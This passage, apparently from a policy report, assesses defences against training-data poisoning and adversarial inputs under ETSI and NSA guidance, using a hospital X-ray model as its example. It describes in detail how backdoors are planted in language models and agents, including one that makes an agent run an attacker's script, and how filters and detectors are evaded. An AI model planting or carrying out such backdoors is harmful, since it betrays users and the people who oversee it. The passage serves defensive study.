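Cryptographic hashes, of the same kind that the hospital checks on its downloaded model, are a more exact defence against split-view poisoning. When curators collect each image $x_i$, they compute $h_i = H(x_i)$, where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and publish the hashes with the list. The developer later downloads $x_i'$ and discards it if $H(x_i')$ differs from $h_i$. Someone who has since bought the domain can change the image, but the developer will discard the new one, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

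After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the attack, six datasets added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't help unless developers check them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. A standard should therefore require curators to publish hashes and developers to check them.

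Hash checks also discard a lot of good data. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode images, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A developer who enforced the check would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, and presumably very little of the lost data was poisoned. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes them.

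A matching hash shows that an image hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the image was clean at that point. If an attacker already controlled the page when the image was collected, the poisoned image will pass every later hash check. Similarly, a matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor in a supplied model.

Curators can prevent others from changing the images behind a dataset's links by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly for that reason. Its images are in the public domain, which is rarely true of medical images. Lists of links are still used. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding an image set from such a list, with software that skips dead links and tries others from the list until it has 100,000 complete images. The software checks for partial downloads and error pages disguised as images, but an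 attacker could pass these checks by sending a complete image.

Image hashes leave the labels unprotected. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that classify sounds, proposes hashing each file together with its label. For an X-ray with identifier $\text{id}_i$, label $y_i$ and file hash $h_i$, this would give

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the values end to end. The software hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, called the root. If anyone flips a single label, the root changes, and the training program stops before loading any data. Showing that one image belongs to a set of a million takes only about 20 hashes. If the label was wrong when the hospital computed the root, though, the root protects the wrong label.

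### What ETSI's record can trace

ETSI EN 304 223 requires documentation of public training data (provision 5.2.4-2) and recommends recording the address and time of collection (provision 5.2.4-2.1). These two details let a developer trace split-view poisoning fairly well. Suppose researchers report in June that someone bought a lapsed domain on 3 March and replaced the chest X-rays on it. A hospital that recorded addresses and times can search its records for the domain and set aside every image it downloaded from there after 3 March. Downloading the images again in June would not show what the hospital received in the spring. Even with a perfect record, the hospital may have run a poisoned model for three months before the report.

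The two provisions fit frontrunning less well. A developer who downloads a Wikipedia snapshot on 10 June can truthfully record that date, but the malicious edit may have been online for ten minutes on 1 June. To find it, the developer needs the date of the snapshot and the revision of each article. Records of datasets distributed as lists of links also need to identify the version. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after an investigator found child sexual abuse material in it, and that its developers released a version without the links to that material in August 2024, so "LAION-5B" in a data record could now mean either version.

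Recording a file's web address and download time does not prove which file arrived, since a website can send different files to different visitors. Adding a hash of each file as received would fix this, and takes 32 bytes per file, or 32 megabytes for a million images. A standard could reasonably require all three details for data that developers collect from the web. Developers can record them with a few lines of code, and an assessor can check the records by picking entries at random, hashing the stored files again and comparing the results.

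Both provisions cover only public data. The hospital's own archive is covered by broader requirements in EN 304 223 to keep an audit trail for datasets and to track, authenticate and secure them. These requirements don't specify what each record must contain. ETSI's report TR 104 048 examines how developers source data and where a standard on data integrity might fill gaps.

### The 2025 guidance on data security

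NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) goes further, but it is non-binding guidance. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance describes both of the attacks above and calls them viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data.

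The agencies recommend that organisations digitally sign their original data and that each person who changes the data sign the new version. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A hash also shows whether a file has changed, but someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too. They could not forge the signature without the key. Developers can sign model files in the same way. *Sentry* (2025) explains that signing data or models lets the recipient verify that nobody tampered with the file on the way. A valid signature does not show that the signer's data were good.

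To track provenance, the agencies recommend a signed database that people can add to but not edit, so that no single person can change earlier records unnoticed. If an engineer permanently crops an X-ray, for example, the cropped version goes in as a new entry. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation stops the run and audits the data. This should detect changes an intruder makes to stored images, but it won't detect images that were poisoned before they arrived, so the agencies also want organisations to check data for malicious material before signing it.

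Such a database may conflict with duties to delete personal data, and the agencies concede that organisations may have to remove old material. If data protection law allows, the hospital could delete an image but keep its hash. If someone later published the poisoned files, the hospital could still check whether it had trained on them.

In the guidance, trusted storage means encrypted data on certified devices, strict access controls, and isolated environments for sensitive processing. Assessors already know how to check these ordinary security measures.

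The advice on suppliers is weaker. NSA tells buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign this without ever having checked for poisoned data. Elsewhere the agencies more usefully ask suppliers to describe their filtering and give evidence, such as test results, that it works. They also say that prescribing precise filtering methods is currently impractical, so an assessor would have no fixed standard for judging that evidence.

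Data crawled from the web has no curated original to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would suit common subjects such as cats, but the hospital went to the web for rare diseases, and an X-ray it needs may appear on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until better infrastructure exists, which seems right for a hospital.

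### Labels, feedback, fine-tuning sets and synthetic data

Some training data never had a web address, and each source of it needs its own check. When a contractor supplies the labels, the files can be perfectly genuine while the answers are false. The hospital can have its own radiologists re-read a random sample. If a share $p$ of the labels is false and the radiologists re-read $n$ images without making mistakes, the chance of finding at least one false label is

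$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of labels are false, re-reading a sample of 300 images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. If a malicious contractor falsifies only 50 of 100,000 labels, that chance falls to 14%, and the hospital might take the one it finds for an honest mistake. Sampling each reader's work separately is more effective. If all 50 false labels are among 2,000 images that one reader marked as normal, re-reading 100 of those gives a 92% chance of finding at least one. Every label should therefore carry the reader's signature, which also lets the hospital withdraw all of that reader's work later.

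In its implementation guide TR 104 128, ETSI (2025) suggests asking outside data providers for assurances that they handle data securely. These assurances are worth getting, but they wouldn't replace the second reading.

User feedback is different because the people who supply it keep changing and an attacker may need only a login. NSA and its partners want organisations to hold feedback to the same security standards as other training data. ETSI requires developers to repeat their checks and sanitisation whenever they revise a model in response to feedback. For the hospital's monthly retraining, the record should show which account made each correction and when. The hospital could also keep corrections out of training for a few weeks, as proposed for Wikipedia, so that colleagues have time to notice bad ones. It could also limit how many corrections each account can contribute, although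 an attacker with several accounts who is willing to wait could still get bad corrections into the training data.

A fine-tuning set, such as 2,000 model letters for the drafting system, is often small enough for people to read in full. Someone other than the author should approve each letter, and the hospital should sign the finished set. EN 304 223 recommends documenting the sources of fine-tuning data but does not require it. That seems too weak when the set is small enough to make the work manageable.

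Synthetic data come from another program, such as an image generator that makes extra X-rays of a rare disease. The generator may itself have learned from poisoned data. A radiologist can reject anatomically impossible images, but probably wouldn't notice a faint trigger pattern. The record for each synthetic image should therefore include the exact version of the generator, its settings, and any real images it started from. If the generator later turns out to be compromised, the hospital can at least use these records to find every image it produced.

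### A data record for the hospital

An entry for one downloaded X-ray might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PX-048213 |
| Source | Public chest X-ray collection, list version 3 |
| Address | Full address of the image file |
| Collected by curators | 9 October 2025 |
| Downloaded by hospital | 12 March 2026, 09:32 UTC |
| Curators' hash | Published value; matches the file received |
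| Hash of file received | SHA-256 value |
| Label | "No nodule", signed by contractor's reader 7 |
| Second reading | Not in sample |
| Changes | Resized 14 March 2026; new hash; signed by engineer |
| Dataset version | 5, with signed root |
| Models trained on it | 5.0, 5.1 |

The entry would expose some attacks before training and help with others only after someone had discovered them:

| Attack | Exposed before training? | Use of the record after discovery |
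|---|---|---|
| New domain owner replaces the image after the curators collected it | Yes, if the curators published a hash | Finds other images from the same domain |
| Attacker controls the page when the curators collect it | No | Finds the image and the models trained on it |
| Contractor's reader gives a false label | Only if a second reading catches it | Finds all labels by the same reader |
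| Intruder changes a stored image or label after signing | Yes | Shows which entry changed |
| Employee with a signing key makes a harmful change | Not by the signature alone | Shows whose key signed it |
| Someone trains the model on other data than the record lists | No | None |

The last attack is also a problem for assessors, who can compare every stored file with its hash and still not know whether the model learned from those files. Researchers are working on proofs that would show this. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes tying a language model's answers to an authorised dataset without revealing the dataset, which would suit confidential scans. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to bind proofs of fine-tuning to the provenance of the data. Most systems that check training data can show only that a given item was used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to prove that an item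 was not used, which the hospital would want to do after a poisoning report. The same paper describes earlier proofs of the training process as needing a lot of computation, and some of them work only for tiny models, so it would be premature for a standard to require such a proof from a hospital. For now, an assessor would have to inspect the training logs, compare the root that the training program recorded with the signed one, and find out who could have altered either.

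## Can poisoned data and hidden backdoors be found or contained?

The hospital's data record helps it trace poisoned X-rays after someone reports an attack, but it would be better to remove them before training, or at least to detect a backdoor in the finished model. Whether developers can do either depends on how poisoning works.

### The attacker's choice and the developer's

Data poisoning is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the examples that the attacker adds. The developer trains on both and ends up with the weights

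$$w^*(P)=\arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} L\big(f_w(x),y\big).$$

The attacker can't set the weights directly but can choose $P$, and so tries to solve

$$\max_{P:\,|P|\le m} A\big(w^*(P)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples the attacker can get into the data, and $A$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. In an attack on general accuracy, $A$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, $A$ is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer, and the attacker also wants all other inputs to get normal answers.

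An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate $P$, but an attacker rarely needs an exact solution to plant a backdoor. If someone adds X-rays to the training data that all have a small mark in one corner and the label "no nodule", the model will learn to treat the mark as a sign that there is no nodule, because doing so reduces the loss.

The attacker has to commit to the poisoned data $P$ before the developer picks filters, a training method and tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. But moving second helps only if the developer has a filter or test that works even against an attacker who expected it.

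Accuracy tests don't reveal backdoors. Accuracy is an average over test images, so if a share $q$ of them contain the trigger and the model treats the rest normally, the backdoor can lower accuracy by at most $q$. In the hospital's held-out images, $q$ is zero. In practice, poisoning also slightly affects answers on images without the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits changed ordinary accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points, while the classifiers gave the attacker's answer for at least 96.7% of images with the trigger. Flipping labels, by contrast, visibly lowered accuracy.

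ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (provision 5.2.3-3). This would expose a model that performs worse than its supplier claims, but a model with a well-made backdoor would pass.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe how much an attacker could poison as a share of the training data. That made large language models look fairly safe, since most attackers could not plant even 0.1% of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. It reported the largest poisoning experiments at the time on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text.

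The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, which comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They trained the rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, on 10 or 40 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

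They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and a rise of 50 means visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest.

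The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and users would notice it at once. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or get past safety guardrails. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened. The largest model they tested was also small compared with today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis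 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably treats the result as a sign that such attacks are plausible, not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

### Why a percentage cap fails

If a standard allowed at most 0.1% of a model's training text to come from unverified sources, the 13-billion-weight model could still train on 260 million unverified tokens, more than 600 times what the attack used. To keep out 250 poisoned documents, the cap would have to be below 0.00016%, or a tenth of that for a training set ten times as large. Nobody who trains on web text could comply with such a cap. A fixed percentage also allows more poisoned documents as training sets grow, even though the attacker doesn't need more.

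A cap on the share of poisoned data would do more to limit general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, so a smaller share did less harm. They did not measure backdoors.

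Later work supports counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but it doesn't support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. A standard could not adopt 750 as a safe limit either, because the threshold seems to depend on the planted behaviour, the model and the attacker's skill.

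In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, designed to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when it saw a trigger. They poisoned pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a user's computer. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily occur in an honest request. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and after pretraining the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

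This experiment cannot show whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, because models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The poisoned 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the team cut this to 2,500 and used a rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. That rate is low, but an agent with many users might give the attacker thousands of chances.

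Attackers also have to get their documents past the developers' ordinary selection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments posted under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

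$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

and an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Automated posting could manage that. However, the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments could well be too few.

Limiting the number of documents from each unverified source would make more sense than setting a percentage. If each website could supply at most 50, an attacker would need five sites to place 250 documents. Lapsed domains are cheap, so the limit would make an attack more expensive but not prevent it.

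### The duty to sanitise data

ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, data custodians and operators to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when designing a model, to the extent that they have access to the data and inputs. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, "ensuring data integrity and security". The provision doesn't specify a method or a success rate, so a developer who runs any reasonable filter could claim to comply. Read strictly, though, the definition requires a result that no filter can guarantee.

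Many filters represent each training example as a list of numbers and discard outliers, such as examples that lie far from their nearest neighbours, have an unusually high loss, or stand out along the main directions in which the data vary. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that get past all of these filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences, so a filter tested only on those attacks would have seemed to work.

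Koh and colleagues added a condition to the optimisation problem that requires every example in $P$ to pass the filter. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that one way to meet this condition is to place poisoned examples near one another. Each example then has close neighbours, so a filter that removes isolated points will keep them all.

Koh and colleagues attacked general accuracy, and a developer with a trusted test set would have noticed the damage. The same test would not reveal a backdoor, and the training examples that create one can look ordinary. The most effective documents that Hu and colleagues planted were plain technical prose, such as notes on a software change, rather than imitations of an agent's conversations. They stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact.

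A filter can still make an attack harder. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker has to plant about 2,500, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. An attacker with automated tools might manage even that, and one who knows the filter can probably lower the share it catches. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed unnatural poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

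Outlier filters can also remove the X-rays of rare diseases that the hospital went to the web to get, because those X-rays are outliers too.

Developers can meet provision 5.2.1-4.1, and an assessor can check that a filter ran, without anyone learning much about the poisoned data that remains. The provision would be more useful if developers also had to state which attacks each filter is meant to catch, test it by planting poisoned examples designed to get past it, and report the share it caught and the amount of clean data lost.

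### Partition and vote

Developers can also leave the poison in and limit its influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ groups, using a hash function to assign each example, and trains a separate classifier on each group. The classifiers then vote on every new image. An added example lands in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, however the attacker designed it. This holds as long as training is deterministic, meaning that the same group always produces the same classifier.

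Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 classifiers. For one X-ray, 620 vote "nodule", 300 vote "no nodule" and 80 vote for other findings. The attacker's best move is to turn "nodule" votes into "no nodule" votes, since each of these reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 160 such changes, both answers have 460 votes. A fixed order of the classes breaks ties. If "nodule" comes first, the output survives 160 poisoned examples, and if "no nodule" comes first it survives 159. With $n_A$ votes for the winner $A$ and $n_B$ for the runner-up $B$, the guaranteed number is

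$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 0 if $A$ wins a tie and 1 if $B$ does. This is a form of certified robustness, here against changes to the training data.

Adding or deleting an example counts as one change. Altering an existing X-ray counts as two, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may land in a different group. A certificate for 160 changes therefore covers 80 altered images.

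The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. The hospital can count the votes on every new X-ray, including one with an undiscovered trigger. If the attacker added no more than $r$ examples, the hospital gets the answer clean training would have given.

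Accuracy falls because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they certified at least half against nine.

The loss would fall hardest on rare diseases. If the hospital has 100,000 X-rays, each of its 1,000 classifiers trains on about 100. Suppose 500 of the X-rays show a particular rare disease. The chance that a given classifier never sees it is

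$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{500}\approx 0.61.$$

About 600 of the classifiers would have no basis for voting for the disease, so it would usually lose the vote even when the X-ray shows it clearly. With 20 groups, the classifiers would be much better, but the hospital could never certify robustness against more than ten poisoned examples.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the basic method by using each example in several classifiers, which gives stronger certificates. Better voting schemes may not add much more, though. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

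Levine and Feizi offer a version for false labels, in which every classifier trains on all the images but uses only its own group's labels. This would suit the hospital, since the images its contractor labels are genuine. But one reader who labelled 2,000 images could falsify far more than 160 labels.

An assessor could check such a certificate quite precisely by retraining a few of the classifiers and recounting the votes. A standard could therefore offer the certificate as an option for simple classifiers with plenty of data. For a large language model, the developer would have to pretrain hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the text, and none would perform well.

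### Searching a finished model

The hospital downloaded its base model from someone else, so it could not filter or partition the training data and can only examine the finished model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded several years of work on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

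Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the examiner has others for comparison, but it loses much of its power on large ones. Trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the examiner picks a possible target answer $y'$ and searches for a small pattern $\delta$ that produces it on many different images:

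$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y'\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|.$$

The second term penalises large patterns, with a weight $\lambda$ that the examiner chooses. The examiner repeats the search for each answer the classifier can give. If a tiny pattern is enough to produce "no nodule" while every other answer needs a large one, the model may well have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computation.

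A small pattern can have a large effect on a model's output even if nobody planted it. Models can learn false shortcuts from data nobody has tampered with, as the husky classifier did with snow, and an examiner may find one of these instead of a backdoor. The hospital would still want to know about it, because an attacker could use it as they would a backdoor.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to adapt them extensively. Large language models were the hardest case because they have no short list of possible answers to test, and the trigger could be a phrase, a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models.

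Some newer results are more encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of a public model with 7 billion weights, whose backdoor is triggered when a prompt starts with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The search ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them triggered the backdoor. In another model, where the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the search found role-play as an archaic character. These results would give an examiner a good hint about where to look, but they don't measure how often the method would miss an unknown backdoor, because the backdoors in these tests were already known.

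*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more general result in the defender's favour. The result applies to backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned data, and to defenders who have the model's weights and know how the attacker trained it. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, can run the same training and learn any rule the attacker could have taught the model this way.

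Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in a sequence of 16 numbers, the poisoned models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When a secret key combined all 16 numbers, both the attack and the defence did no better than guessing.

However, the defender needs labelled examples, and the hospital has no inputs that trigger a backdoor and doesn't know whether one exists. Kaneko also generated examples with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. This worked for triggers of up to eight separate strings, with some added drawbacks, and mostly failed at ten. But the method searched for inputs that would produce the malicious output, which the experimenter already knew and the hospital would have to guess.

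### Backdoors that no examiner can find

An attacker who trains the model or supplies its weights has more options than one who can only add data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about such an attacker.

The first applies to any model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, so that the model answers normally unless the input contains a signature made with the attacker's secret key. In an image, faint differences between pixels could encode the signature. An examiner who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see the backdoor. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which much of internet security also depends on. It also assumes that the examiner cannot look inside the model, because someone who read the weights might notice the extra check.

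The second result holds even if the examiner has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers a narrower class of models. These models use random numbers to turn each input into a long list of features, then learn how to combine the features. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but hide a backdoor. Telling the two apart would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The attacker follows the prescribed training program and uses the prescribed data, so every file would match the hospital's data record.

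These two results mean that a standard cannot soundly require an assessor to confirm that a supplied model has no backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and an ordinary scan may still catch a careless attacker. They are also consistent with Kaneko's result, because the attackers they consider don't depend on poisoned labels. For a small model, a buyer could at least guard against tampered randomness by choosing the random numbers and repeating the training, but this would be far too expensive for a large language model.

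### Living with a backdoor nobody found

Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards particular companies during pretraining and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it in larger models. Hu and colleagues found no such effect in their largest agent, which issued the malicious command for 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning on clean data and for 92.7% after two further rounds. The studies tested behaviours and training methods too different to show why their results disagree, so developers cannot count on clean training to remove a backdoor.

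Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command to do this kind of harm, so the operator can restrict which commands it may run or ask a person to approve risky ones. *SilentCall* proposes a series of detectors for tool calls and reports that they caught every attack in a test with 10,007 cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73% and a delay of about half a second per call. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms, which a small team could review.

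The hospital's X-ray classifier issues no commands. If someone triggers its backdoor, it gives a wrong answer that looks like any other mistake. The main protection is therefore a radiologist who reads the scan without relying on the classifier. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by data poisoning (provision 5.4.2-2), but the logs would contain no sign of the backdoor until someone used the trigger.

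ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" (provision 5.2.1-3.1). If the hospital learns that poisoned X-rays arrived in March, it can go back to the February model, provided it kept the weights and a record of the data used to train them. If the poison was in the first dataset, every version is suspect. Reese and colleagues report that no method is yet certain to remove a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance. The hospital would therefore have to discard the poisoned images and retrain from the base model. If the backdoor came with the base model, the hospital would need a different base model.

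## What limits on inputs protect a system in use?

An attacker without access to the hospital's training data can still craft an X-ray that a clean classifier gets wrong, or write a referral letter that misleads the drafting model. Operators can use four kinds of limit to guard against such inputs. Format and range checks reject files that break stated rules. Detectors reject inputs that look unlike normal ones. Transformations, such as blurring, alter every input before the model receives it. Action limits restrict what a system may do after it has processed untrusted text.

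### Format and range checks

The hospital's software can check that each scan has the right dimensions and that every pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). These checks catch damaged files and some files designed to crash the program that opens them. An assessor can test the checks in an afternoon by submitting a hundred bad files.

Limits on the format of inputs do not prevent evasion. Suppose an attacker raises some pixels of an X-ray by one grey level and lowers others by one. The new file has the same dimensions, its values are still between 0 and 255, and a scanner could have produced exactly those values for another patient, so no format rule would reject it.

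Very small changes to an image can fool a classifier and still pass a format check. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rounded all their attack images to valid pixel values. One attack on a classifier of everyday photographs succeeded on all 100 images they tried, with a largest change of about 0.004 of the full range, or one grey level. They didn't test X-rays, and fooling another classifier might take larger changes, but those would pass a format check too.

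Format checks alone would probably satisfy ETSI's requirement to sanitise inputs (provision 5.2.1-4.1). The hospital could do more by having its scanners sign each image, so that the classifier's software would detect any change made to the pixels on the network. A partner clinic that submits its own images could still sign one crafted to fool the classifier.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector is meant to notice what a format check cannot, namely that an image is somehow unlike the ones the classifier normally sees. Whether this works depends on how the attacker looks for the crafted image. In the method that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used, the attacker starts from a normal image $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that solves

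$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|^2+c\,\ell(x').$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty $\ell$ that falls as the classifier moves towards the answer the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small pixel changes reduce the sum, and repeat the step many times. If the hospital adds a detector, the attacker adds a penalty $\ell_2$ for setting it off:

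$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big).$$

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors of adversarial inputs, taken from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how the developers trained it but has to build a copy, and one who has the detector itself. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know they existed. Against tailored attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

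One of these detectors used the intermediate values that the classifier computes. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. An attack tailored to the detector evaded it completely. This required changes to the images that were 34% larger on average, but people still couldn't see them.

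Keeping the detector secret helped very little. In a test of another design, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a substitute, crafted images to fool it, and those images fooled the real system 98% of the time.

The hospital might prefer to reject any scan unlike those in its training data. One of the ten detectors did roughly this, by measuring how close an image's values in the classifier's last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs, 80% of the attack images scored as more typical than the originals, because the attack pushes an image towards what the classifier treats as a clear case of the wrong answer. On MNIST, the handwritten digits, the same detector forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, and people began to notice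 them.

Some apparent successes came from quirks of the test images. Another detector separated attacked digits from normal ones because MNIST images have black borders, where the attacks had left faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. X-rays often have black margins too, so a hospital that ran its own trial might be falsely reassured by the same effect.

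A detector of unfamiliar scans would still help catch a knee X-ray in the chest queue. Like the outlier filters for training data, it would also reject some scans that show rare diseases, so the hospital should send rejected scans to a radiologist rather than back to the clinic.

### Sixteen grey levels

Since detecting small changes is difficult, the hospital could try to erase them. One way is to reduce the number of grey levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, the levels lie 17 apart (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255), and the software moves each pixel value $v$ to the nearest one:

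$$q(v)=17\cdot\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{v}{17}\right).$$

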